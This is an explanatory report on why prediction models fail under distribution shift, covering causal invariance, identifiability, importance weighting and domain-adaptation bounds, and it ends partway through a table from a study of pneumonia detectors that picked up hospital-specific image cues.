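# Why prediction models fail on new data distributions: causal invariance and the limits of what source data can identify

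## What a prediction model learns and what can change between training and use

A prediction model is a rule that uses the measured features of a case to guess an outcome that has not yet been measured, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or a default from a loan application. Engineers fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to new ones. The standard theory assumes that the old and new cases come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, point out that people routinely apply statistical procedures across populations, institutions, locations and time periods. The hospital that uses a model, for example, may have different patients and measurement habits from the hospital that supplied the data. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift. Some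 shifts do no harm and others ruin a model, depending largely on which part of the process behind the data has changed.

### What training aims at

Let X denote the features and Y the outcome. The training data come from the source distribution P, and people use the model on data from the target distribution P*. A predictor f uses X to make a guess f(X) of Y, and a loss function measures the error of each guess, for instance as the squared error (Y − f(X))². The risk of f on a distribution is its expected loss there, so every predictor has a source risk and a target risk, which can differ widely.

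The target-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest target risk. Excess risk is a predictor's risk minus the lowest risk attainable on the same distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) takes that minimum over a fixed family of models. The choice of family matters because even the best straight line can predict poorly. In this report, the minimum is over all functions of X unless a family is specified.

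Nobody knows P itself, so ordinary training replaces the source risk with the average loss on the training data and picks the predictor that makes this average smallest. The technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). With enough data the average comes close to the source risk. For squared error, a short calculation shows what the minimum looks like. At any given value x,

E[(Y − f(x))² given X = x] = Var(Y given X = x) + (E[Y given X = x] − f(x))².

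The first term on the right does not depend on f. The second is zero when f(x) equals the average outcome among cases with features x. Similarly, when the model outputs probabilities, the true conditional probabilities uniquely minimize the expected cross-entropy loss and the expected Brier score (squared error on probabilities), as *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) notes in a proof. So the target of ordinary training is P(Y given X) in the source distribution.

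If f can be any function, the minimization above can be done separately at each x, so the solution doesn't depend on P(X), how common each x is. Real model families are more limited. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one feature, in which class 0 is spread evenly over [−3, 1] and class 1 over [−1, 3], with equal numbers in each. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't match these steps however much data it gets. A model family that can't fit everywhere fits best where the training cases are dense, so its solution does depend on P(X).

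### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Any joint distribution of features and outcome splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X) = P(Y) · P(X given Y).

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y given X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X given Y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y given X) itself changes. The terminology varies a good deal. For example, Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela et al., 2009) uses an older name for label shift, "prior probability shift".

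Label shift nearly always changes P(Y given X) as well. Suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of the population is sick, a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of being sick. If half the population is sick, that chance rises to 90%, even though the test works exactly as before. The change is regular enough that *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) corrects for it with weights that depend only on the outcome.

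Both factorizations hold for every joint distribution, so neither gives any reason to expect one factor to stay fixed while the other changes. Such a reason has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Tasche (2023) observes that causal considerations typically lead people to settle on either label shift or covariate shift.

### Mechanisms, on one example

A structural causal model (SCM) is a list of equations, one per variable, that each set a variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as X_i := f_i(pa_i, U_i), where pa_i are the direct causes, or causal parents, of X_i and the noise terms U_i are independent of one another. The sign := marks an assignment, so a change on the right-hand side changes the left, but not the reverse.

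Take an invented clinic that prescribes a drug against high blood pressure. D is the dose, Y is the drop in pressure that follows, and R is the drop that the patient's home monitor displays. With each variable measured from its average, in convenient units, let

D := N_D
Y := D + N_Y
R := Y + N_R

where the three N's are independent normal noise terms with variance 1. A causal mechanism is one of these lines together with the distribution of its noise. D is the only causal parent of Y. R is an anti-causal feature, that is, an effect of the outcome that the model has to predict.

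The best predictor of Y from the dose alone is D itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The best predictor from both features is (D + R)/2, with an error of 1/2. With enough records, ordinary training finds this second predictor, which is the right one for the source distribution. Training does not distinguish between the two features, since both carry information about Y.

An intervention is a change to a mechanism. A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value and cuts it off from its causes, as when the monitor jams and displays the same number for everyone. A soft intervention keeps those causes but changes the function or the noise. If the clinic hands out a cheaper monitor whose noise has variance 9, the error of (D + R)/2 rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while the dose-only predictor's error stays at 1. The new best predictor is 0.9·D + 0.1·R, with an error of 0.9, so the reading still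 helps, but much less than before.

Each of the three lines can change, and the effect on a model depends on the features that the model uses:

| What changes | P(Y given D) | P(Y given R) | P(Y given D and R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's dosing policy (line for D) | same | changes | same |
| The patients' response to the drug (line for Y) | changes | changes | changes |
| The home monitor (line for R) | same | changes | changes |

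A new dosing policy is thus a covariate shift for a model with D among its features. For a model that uses only R, the same policy is a label shift, because P(Y) changes while P(R given Y) does not. A new monitor is a concept shift for every model that uses R, even though the drug's effect has not changed. Terms such as "covariate shift" describe a pair of distributions together with a choice of features, so an event at the clinic can't be classified this way until the features are chosen. Only a change in the patients' response, such as the drug resistance that Barboza and colleagues mention, invalidates all three columns.

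Barboza and colleagues prove that the distribution of the outcome given all its causal parents stays the same when any other mechanism changes, as the column for P(Y given D) illustrates. This may not hold if a parent is left out. In their example, doctors give a treatment mostly to severe patients, who are also less likely to recover. If the mix of severe and mild cases changes, the recovery rate among treated patients changes too, even though the treatment has the same effect as before. This happens because severity is a second parent of recovery, and P(recovery given treatment) averages over it. When nobody has recorded severity, observational data alone cannot show that the mechanism for recovery has stayed the same.

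### Where the idea of invariant mechanisms comes from

We assume that a new monitor does not change the pharmacology, and an SCM makes this assumption about the world explicit. Haavelmo gave the best-known early statement of this kind of assumption in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), where he asked why simple relations that fit past economic data so often fail on new data. He compared them to the relation between the position of a car's gas pedal and its top speed, which could be measured accurately in a series of speed tests on a flat, dry road. A driver could use this relation, but it holds only while every working part of the car stays the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, describe some parts of the car regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo said that the pedal relation has little "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 memorandum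 by Ragnar Frisch. In his account, a relation has more autonomy when a larger share of the conceivable structures of the economy satisfies it.

Haavelmo called relations "confluent" when they come from combining several others. They usually have less autonomy than the relations they combine, and never more. The rule (D + R)/2 is confluent because it combines the line for Y with the line for R, and it fails when either changes. Haavelmo held that we cannot use mathematics to distinguish autonomous relations from confluent ones, and called the task "a problem of actually knowing something about real phenomena". *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (Hoover, 2012) reports that economists widely regard his 1944 work as the founding document of modern econometrics but disagree about its significance. In machine learning, *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl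 et al., 2023) credits Haavelmo with first formalizing the claim that a model which predicts from direct causes stays valid under interventions on the other variables. It lists modularity and the independence of cause and mechanism as later names for this principle.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) applies the idea to learning problems by assuming that, for a cause C and an effect E, P(E given C) contains no information about P(C), so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The paper's example is the splicing of genetic sequences. The basic splicing machinery is plausibly stable across species even though the sequences that go into it differ, so a model of the machinery might carry over from one species to another. P(E) and P(C given E) are not independent in this way, because each depends on both P(C) and P(E given C). This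 matters because much of machine learning predicts causes from effects. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and a digit classifier predicts the intended digit from that image, so P(digit given image) shifts with how often people write sevens.

The assumption can fail if, for example, doctors raise the dose because their patients have grown resistant, since the lines for D and Y then change together. As Haavelmo cautioned, autonomy is relative, and behind any system of relations there may lie a more basic one that explains why those relations change as they do.

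### What "identifiable" means

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. If the quantity differs between two possible worlds that both fit those data and assumptions, more data of the same kind cannot determine its value. Haavelmo also devoted a chapter to this problem, explaining that when economic data satisfy a system of equations under several settings of its parameters, the data cannot provide a unique estimate. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) likewise point out that a larger source sample does not remove this kind of uncertainty about a model's risk in a new setting.

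Suppose the clinic knows that the monitor will change but not how. If the new noise has variance v, the best weight on R is 1/(1 + v), and the old records are compatible with any v. The target-optimal predictor is therefore not identifiable, although the target risk of the dose-only predictor is, because it equals 1 for every v. If the clinic also knows that only the monitor's noise level changes, then doses and readings from new patients are enough to identify the optimal predictor without any true measurements of Y, because the variance of R − D among those patients is 1 + v.

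That solution depends on knowing what changed. Zhang and colleagues state that the target prediction problem is generally not identifiable if source and target may differ arbitrarily. Unlabelled target data, meaning features without outcomes, do not solve this problem. Tasche notes that many joint distributions share the same distribution of features, and such data cannot distinguish between them. Two different causal models can even produce identical training data but require opposite predictions. Identifying the target predictor therefore requires restricting how source and target can differ, for example with an assumption such as covariate shift or with a selection diagram, which is a causal graph that marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ.

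### A straight line on a curve

Ordinary training can miss the predictor that is optimal for the target distribution, even when that predictor is identifiable. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) traces the classic analysis to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira and illustrates his point with a linear model of a quadratic relation.

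Let Y = X² exactly, with no noise. X is uniform on [0, 2] in the source and on [1, 2] in the target, and P(Y given X) is the same in both. The straight line with the lowest squared error on the source is 2x − 2/3, and its error at x is (x − 1)² − 1/3. Averaging the square of that error over [1, 2] gives a target risk of 4/45, or about 0.089. The best line for the target is 3x − 13/6, with a risk of 1/180, or about 0.0056, so the source line's risk on the target is sixteen times that of the best line.

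The line's risk has not risen, however. It was also 4/45 on the source, because the error is symmetric around x = 1, so an engineer who tracked the error after deployment would notice no change. But the line's excess risk among straight lines has grown from 0 to 1/12, because the line was a compromise between the flat and steep parts of the curve, and the target no longer contains the flat part.

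Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each source point by w(x) = P*(x)/P(x), the ratio of the target density to the source density. Because P(Y given X) is the same in both distributions, w(x) · P(x) · P(y given x) equals P*(x) · P(y given x), so the weighted average loss on source data is an unbiased estimate of the target risk. In the example, the source density is 1/2 and the target density is 1 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere, so the weights are 2 on [1, 2] and 0 below it. Weighted training therefore ignores the source points below 1 and, given enough points above 1, arrives at 3x − 13/6.

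Weighting requires no outcomes from the target, but it does require an estimate of the ratio, usually from unlabelled target data. The source must also overlap the target, meaning that it has cases wherever the target does. If the target moves to [2, 3], the fitted line's risk rises to 214/45, about 4.8, and no weighting can help because the source has no points in that interval.

Weighting is also unreliable when the source and target overlap only thinly. Suppose patients over eighty make up 1% of the source and half of the target. Each of them gets a weight of 50, so in a sample of a thousand, about ten patients carry half the total weight. The fitted model then depends heavily on which ten happened to be sampled. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction, and average the models fitted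 with different powers. Extreme weights are also hard to handle in theory, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that they are known exactly.

A more flexible model may need no weights. A parabola fitted on [0, 2] without weights recovers x² exactly, which is optimal on any target. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) likewise advises medical researchers that reweighting helps when a model is too constrained but is unnecessary when the model is correctly specified and there is enough data. Ge and colleagues prove that when a parametric family contains the true P(Y given X) and some regularity conditions hold, plain maximum likelihood on n source points has a target excess risk of order Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, and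 no other method improves on this by more than a constant factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much information a typical source or target case carries about the model's parameters. The trace is large when target predictions depend on parameters about which source cases carry little information. When the family does not contain the true P(Y given X), the guarantee no longer holds, and in certain worst cases weighting is the best available method.

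This is less clearly reassuring for large neural networks. Gogolashvili and colleagues argue that extra capacity brings a model family closer to containing the true function, which would explain why experiments with such networks often find little benefit from weighting. They also show that flexible models can still be misspecified, for instance when the family contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump, and that weighting then matters again. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that the prediction rule may need to change even when P(Y given X) does not, because learning from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well only where the source has many cases.

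Flexibility also doesn't make up for a lack of overlap between the training data and the new data. The parabola succeeds on [2, 3] because its form happens to be right. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the closest training case, fits the curve almost perfectly on [0, 2] with enough data, but predicts 4 for every x above 2. Its risk on [2, 3] is about 7.5, higher than the straight line's.

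## Two causal worlds with the same training data and opposite best predictions

The clinic's old records did not show how a new monitor would behave, which was enough to make the best new predictor unidentifiable. Even knowing exactly what changed may not be enough to identify it, because the effect of a change depends on which variables cause which. This can happen with only two binary variables.

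Imagine a panel with two lamps, X and Y, whose wiring is out of sight. Each lamp is on (1) half the time and off (0) half the time, and a long log shows them in the same state 90% of the time:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An engineer wants to predict Y from X. The best rule for this log is "predict Y = X", which errs 10% of the time. Two different wirings would produce the log. In world A, X causes Y:

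X := C
Y := X ⊕ N

In world B, Y causes X:

Y := C
X := Y ⊕ N

Here C is a fair coin, N equals 1 with probability 0.1, and the two are independent. The operation ⊕ N flips the value when N is 1 and leaves it unchanged when N is 0.

Now an electrician fits an inverter to lamp X, so that X is on whenever it would have been off, and vice versa. This changes only the line for X. In world A, X is still a fair coin flip, and Y still copies it. In world B, X becomes a noisy negation of Y, so the lamps agree only 10% of the time.

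| Rule | Error in the source (both worlds) | Error in the target, world A | Error in the target, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict Y = X | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Predict the opposite of X | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Always give the same answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

New readings of X alone don't help the engineer, because X is on half the time in both worlds. A visible change in X would not help either, so the problem doesn't depend on the target looking exactly like the source in world A. Suppose that the electrician's new part leaves X on 70% of the time. In world A, the part could set X by flipping a biased coin, and "predict Y = X" would still err 10% of the time. In world B, the part could switch X on in 90% of the cases where Y is off and in 50% of those where Y is on. X would again be on 70% of the time overall, but "predict Y = X" would err 70% of the time and the opposite rule only 30%.

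### Why a longer log does not help

A learning algorithm turns data into a predictor, perhaps using random numbers. Worlds A and B produce any given log, and any series of later readings of X, with the same probability, so the algorithm is equally likely to produce any particular predictor in either world. But the two target errors of every rule in the table add up to 100%, so the lower an algorithm's average error is in one world, the higher it is in the other, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below 50% in both. A longer log doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the four probabilities in the first table, which are the same in both worlds.

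By the same argument, a target quantity is not identifiable if it differs between two models that fit the data and the assumptions equally well. One such pair is enough to disprove identifiability, but a proof must cover every pair of models that fit. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) defines a target prediction as transportable only if it is the same under all source and target models that fit the source distribution and the stated causal knowledge.

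Pairs like these two causal worlds are not rare. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites the causal hierarchy theorem (Bareinboim et al., 2022), which shows that purely observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

The engineer can choose between the rules with other kinds of data. With five records of both lamps from after the change, she can check whether the lamps mostly agree or mostly differ and pick the right rule with a probability above 99%. Before the change, she could have switched X by hand to see whether Y followed.

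She could also open the panel. If she finds the wiring of world A, the old rule remains optimal whatever the electrician does to X, because P(Y given X) is then the mechanism that produces Y. If she finds the wiring of world B, she also needs to know what the electrician did, because an inverter would reverse the best rule and a new bulb would not.

Some methods try to infer the causal direction from observational data, but this requires extra assumptions. Richens and Everitt cite as an example a 2008 paper by Hoyer and colleagues on nonlinear relations with additive noise. No such method can work for the lamps, because the first table stays the same when X and Y are swapped, and so no calculation based on it can favour one direction.

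### Feature values that the source never contained

Both lamps take all their possible states before and after the change. A separate problem arises when the target contains feature values that never occur in the source. Suppose lamp X can also glow red but never did while the log was running. Even if the engineer knows that the wiring is that of world A and that P(Y given X) has not changed, P(Y given X = red) could be anything, because the log has no red cases from which to estimate it.

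*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, all with label 1. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially because no point occurs in both distributions. The two distributions are also similar. With a thousand points in each, the source and target probabilities of any interval differ by at most 0.001. But the rule "always predict 0" is perfect on the source and wrong on every target case.

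This matters in practice because most feature spaces are huge. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if there are far more possible feature values than data points, the same value is unlikely to appear in both the training and the test sample. If none does, the two samples are consistent with covariate shift whatever their labels are.

### The domain-adaptation bound

A more forgiving approach is to ask how much worse a predictor can get, given some measure of how far apart source and target are. The best-known answer is a bound from 2006, which Ben-David and colleagues restate. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, with the error rate as the risk. For every predictor h in a family H,

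target risk of h ≤ source risk of h + d + λ.

The divergence d compares the source and target feature distributions. For any two predictors in H, each distribution assigns a probability to the region where the predictors disagree. d is twice the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of predictors in H. It doesn't depend on labels, so unlabelled samples from both distributions are enough to estimate it.

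The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single predictor in H achieves. A small λ means that at least one predictor in H works well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let g be the predictor that achieves λ. On the target, h can err only where g errs or where h and g disagree, so the target risk of h is at most the target risk of g plus the target probability of disagreement. That probability exceeds the source probability of disagreement by at most d/2. On the source, h and g can disagree only where one of them errs, so the source probability of disagreement is at most the sum of their source risks. Combining these inequalities shows that the target risk of h is at most its source risk plus d/2 plus λ, which is slightly tighter than the stated bound.

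For the lamps, let H contain all four possible rules: predict X, predict its opposite, always predict 0 and always predict 1. X has the same distribution before and after the inverter, so d = 0. In world B, the source and target errors of every rule add up to 1, so λ = 1. The bound for "predict Y = X" is then

0.1 + 0 + 1 = 1.1,

which is uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. In world A, λ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and the bound is 0.3, which would be quite useful. But the engineer cannot know which of the two bounds applies. λ depends on target labels, and everything she can observe is compatible with both 0.2 and 1.

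A tighter bound would not fix this. Lecture slides by Tian (2024) give a variant that replaces λ with the average difference between the source and target values of P(Y = 1 given X), and d with the total variation distance. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. With unlimited source data, the variant gives 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 0.9 in world B, which equals the true error. But calculating the 0.8 requires the target values of P(Y = 1 given X), which aren't in the log.

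The bound can also be uninformative when the shift does not make the old rule any less accurate. Suppose that in world A the electrician leaves X permanently on. The old rule still errs 10% of the time, but d is now 1 because the probability that X is on has risen from one half to one. The bound is then 0.1 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) argues that distance-based guarantees in general can be vacuous when a shift is large but affects only certain mechanisms.

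### The impossibility theorems of 2010

The 2006 bound describes ordinary training, which picks a predictor without using unlabelled target data. An algorithm that uses this data might work without a small d or a small λ, so Ben-David and colleagues consider any algorithm that receives m labelled source cases and n unlabelled target cases. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target risk is close to the lowest in H. A condition on source and target suffices for adaptation if one algorithm succeeds on every pair that meets it, with sample sizes that depend only on the required accuracy and confidence.

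If d and λ are both small, even ordinary training is enough. The two theorems show that neither condition can be dropped, even when the covariate shift assumption holds.

One theorem concerns covariate shift when d is small but λ can be arbitrarily large. It assumes that the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way, is much smaller than the number of possible feature values. This holds for any H with a finite VC dimension on an infinite feature space. Under this assumption, for every ε > 0 there are a source distribution and a target feature distribution with d ≤ ε for which no algorithm is reliable. For these distributions, whatever the algorithm and sample sizes, some labelling that respects covariate shift makes the algorithm err on at least half of the target with probability at least one half.

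The proof uses the odd and even points again. In the source, the odd points all have label 0. The even points all have label 1 in one candidate target and label 0 in another. Both candidates satisfy covariate shift, and the algorithm's input is the same in either case. The errors of any predictor it outputs therefore add up to 1 across the two candidates, as in the lamp example.

The other theorem assumes covariate shift and a small λ but puts no limit on d. On some part of the feature space, the sets of points that predictors in H label 1 must be nested inside one another, and there must be more than two distinct sets. Threshold rules on a line and linear classifiers in higher dimensions both meet this condition. The conclusion is the same, with λ ≤ ε in place of d ≤ ε.

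Its proof builds on an example in which importance weighting can either help or hurt. The source is uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target lies entirely between 0.9 and 1. Each predictor in H outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.7, which misclassifies the source points above 0.9. Weighted training uses only those points, so it predicts 1 there. With the same training data, weighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

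In that example, the labels of 0 violate the covariate shift assumption. For the theorem, Ben-David and colleagues remove the violation by interleaving source and target points above 0.9, so no point belongs to both.

Neither theorem covers the lamp example. Both theorems assume covariate shift, meaning that P(Y given X) stays the same, and the difficulty comes from a lack of overlap between source and target. In the lamp example, both possible values of X occur in the source and the target, but P(Y given X) changes in world B. Ben-David and colleagues add that the difficulty is much the same when the points missing from the source are given a tiny probability there. Unlimited source data would then identify the target labels, but no fixed sample size would be large enough for every case.

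Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, report that the total amount of data an algorithm needs similarly grows without limit as the feature space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. But they also describe settings in which most of these data can be unlabelled target cases, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones. So unlabelled target data sometimes provably help, although they can't help decide between the two wirings after the inverter.

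### What can take the place of a causal assumption

To guarantee the engineer an error below 50%, a method has to rule out world A or world B. Her data cannot rule out either one, so the method has to assume that something stays the same, or nearly the same.

Source data can also be useful under assumptions other than a constant P(Y given S) for some set of features S. In an example by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, the features are three digits, and the source outcome is the first digit minus the second, modulo 10, with some noise. In the target, the outcome is the third digit minus the second. No subset of the digits has the same P(Y given S) in both distributions. But someone who knows that the subtraction mechanism is the same, and which digits enter it in each setting, can learn subtraction from the source and apply it to the right digits in the target without any target data. If the mechanism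 of the outcome may change, however, in their analysis the source data don't help, and the error falls only as labelled target cases accumulate.

An assumption about distance can play the same role without any causal content. Suppose the engineer assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of X and Y is at most 0.1. The error of "predict Y = X" then cannot rise above 20%. The rule remains optimal as long as the distance is below 0.2, because a smaller shift cannot reverse the majority at either value of X. The target in world B is at a distance of 0.8, so the assumption excludes it. But the old log provides no evidence for the assumption, so the engineer would have to justify it in some other way, perhaps from experience with earlier repairs.

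Assuming smoothness can help with missing feature values. If labels cannot change abruptly between neighbouring points, an even-numbered point between two odd-numbered points with label 0 must also have label 0, so only one of the two candidate targets remains. Smoothness does not help with the lamps, because it only constrains how labels vary across values of X, and there P(Y given X) changes between distributions at the same values of X.

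*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines smoothness with the assumption that two hidden variables generate each image: c, which determines the label, and s, which does not. The new image has a familiar value of c but an s outside the source range. The paper proves that c is identifiable under either of two sets of conditions. If s can affect every pixel, as a camera angle does, then c must have finitely many values, the images of different classes must be well separated, and the new s must lie close to the source range. For example, a cat is still recognizable from the side, but from behind it might be mistaken for another animal. If s affects only a few pixels, such as those in the background, it can be arbitrarily far from anything in the source, so a cow would still be recognizable on the moon. Neither result applies if s also influences the label.

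### The converse: robust behaviour reveals the causal model

So far, we have used causal models to find good predictions. Conversely, Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, prove that an agent that makes good decisions after a sufficiently wide range of changes must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Prediction is a special case in which the decision is the guess and the utility is minus the loss. They consider "local interventions", which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. The inverter and holding X at 1 are both examples. They also allow mixtures, which choose between several interventions at random. The agent knows which intervention or mixture is in force but cannot retrain.

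For almost all decision tasks that meet two conditions, the optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine both the causal graph and the joint distribution of every variable that influences the utility, including variables that the agent never observes. The conditions are:

- The decision does not affect the variables through which the environment influences the utility. Ordinary classification and regression satisfy this, but most control problems do not.
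- The best policy depends on the distribution of the environment. Otherwise an agent could be robust without knowing anything.

The proof also assumes that each variable has finitely many values, that the model includes all common causes and that the utility function is known. "Almost all" excludes coincidences in which a variable matters for the outcome but never for the decision. In one of the paper's examples, a variable changes the variance of the utility but not its expected value, so no decision depends on it.

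In the lamp example, one question is enough to tell the two worlds apart. An agent that knows about the inverter and predicts optimally will answer "Y = X" in world A and "the opposite of X" in world B. To recover the probabilities as well, Richens and Everitt look for the point at which the agent's answer changes. In this test, the agent has to guess Y without seeing X, while an observer holds X on at all times and forces Y off with probability 1 − q. Let p be the probability that Y is on when X is held on and Y is not forced off. Y is then on with probability q·p, so the best guess switches from "off" to "on" when q reaches 1/(2p). An observer who varies q and sees the switch at about 0.56 can conclude that p = 0.9, the value in world A. In world B, holding X on has no effect on Y, so p = 0.5 and "on" never becomes the better guess.

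When X is held off instead, Y is on with probability 0.1 in world A and 0.5 in world B. Y therefore responds to X only in world A. In larger systems, the proof works backwards from the utility, one variable at a time, holding all the others fixed so that the variable's distribution depends only on its causal parents.

Real agents are not optimal, so a further theorem allows each policy to fall short of the best by up to δ in expected utility. The recovered model is then approximate. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables and recovered the causal models from the agents' decisions. They also prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

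The theorem implies that a transfer learning algorithm can guarantee good performance under all these changes only if it implicitly solves a causal discovery problem. If the training data don't determine the causal direction between X and Y, no algorithm can give that guarantee. Unlabelled target data can sometimes determine the direction. Suppose the engineer knows that someone has changed Y so that it is on 90% of the time. Lamp X will then be on 82% of the time in world B but still 50% in world A, so the engineer can tell which world it is from readings of X alone.

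The premise is very demanding, though. The interventions include forcing Y on and forcing Y off while X stays the same, and no single rule for predicting Y from X is right in both cases. An ordinary classifier applies one rule everywhere, so it never satisfies the premise. Only a system that receives a description of the change, or some data from the target, could do so. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge their risks without first experimenting on them, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem implies much less about a model that has worked at only a few new hospitals.

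Here, "learned a causal model" means that the agent's policy, as a function of the intervention, contains the same information as the causal model. The theorem does not show that the agent stores a graph or reasons with one, and an observer may have to ask what the agent would do under a great many hypothetical interventions to extract the information.

Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, since they had excluded these mainly to simplify the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also examine what capable agents must know about their environments. The 2024 theorems do not cover selection bias or the addition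 of new variables. They also leave open how much causal knowledge follows from robustness to a smaller set of changes, although Richens and Everitt expect some to follow.

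## Chest X-ray models moved to another hospital

The engineer had to find out which lamp drives the other, but doctors already know that pneumonia causes the lung shadows on a chest X-ray. The image also contains traces of the hospital that took it, and a model can use these to predict disease.

### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a network trained at one hospital works at another. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Prevalence, the share of images with the disease, differed enormously between them:

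| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

They trained a standard image-recognition network on the NIH images, on the Mount Sinai images and on both together, and tested each version on images it had not seen. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

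| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did clearly worse at the other's hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise.

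The 0.931, the highest result in the table, is misleading because in nearly three quarters of the pairs used to calculate it, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed that ranking images by hospital alone gives 0.861. Within each hospital, the model trained on both was about as good as the model trained there. In Indiana it lost an advantage that existed only when the test mixed the two hospitals, so its drop to 0.815 doesn't show that pooling the data made it worse.

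A version of the network trained to recognize hospitals correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

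The same thing happened within Mount Sinai, where a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use these image differences to predict pneumonia.

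To test whether differences in prevalence make a network rely on the hospital, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals. Every set had an overall prevalence of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
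| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

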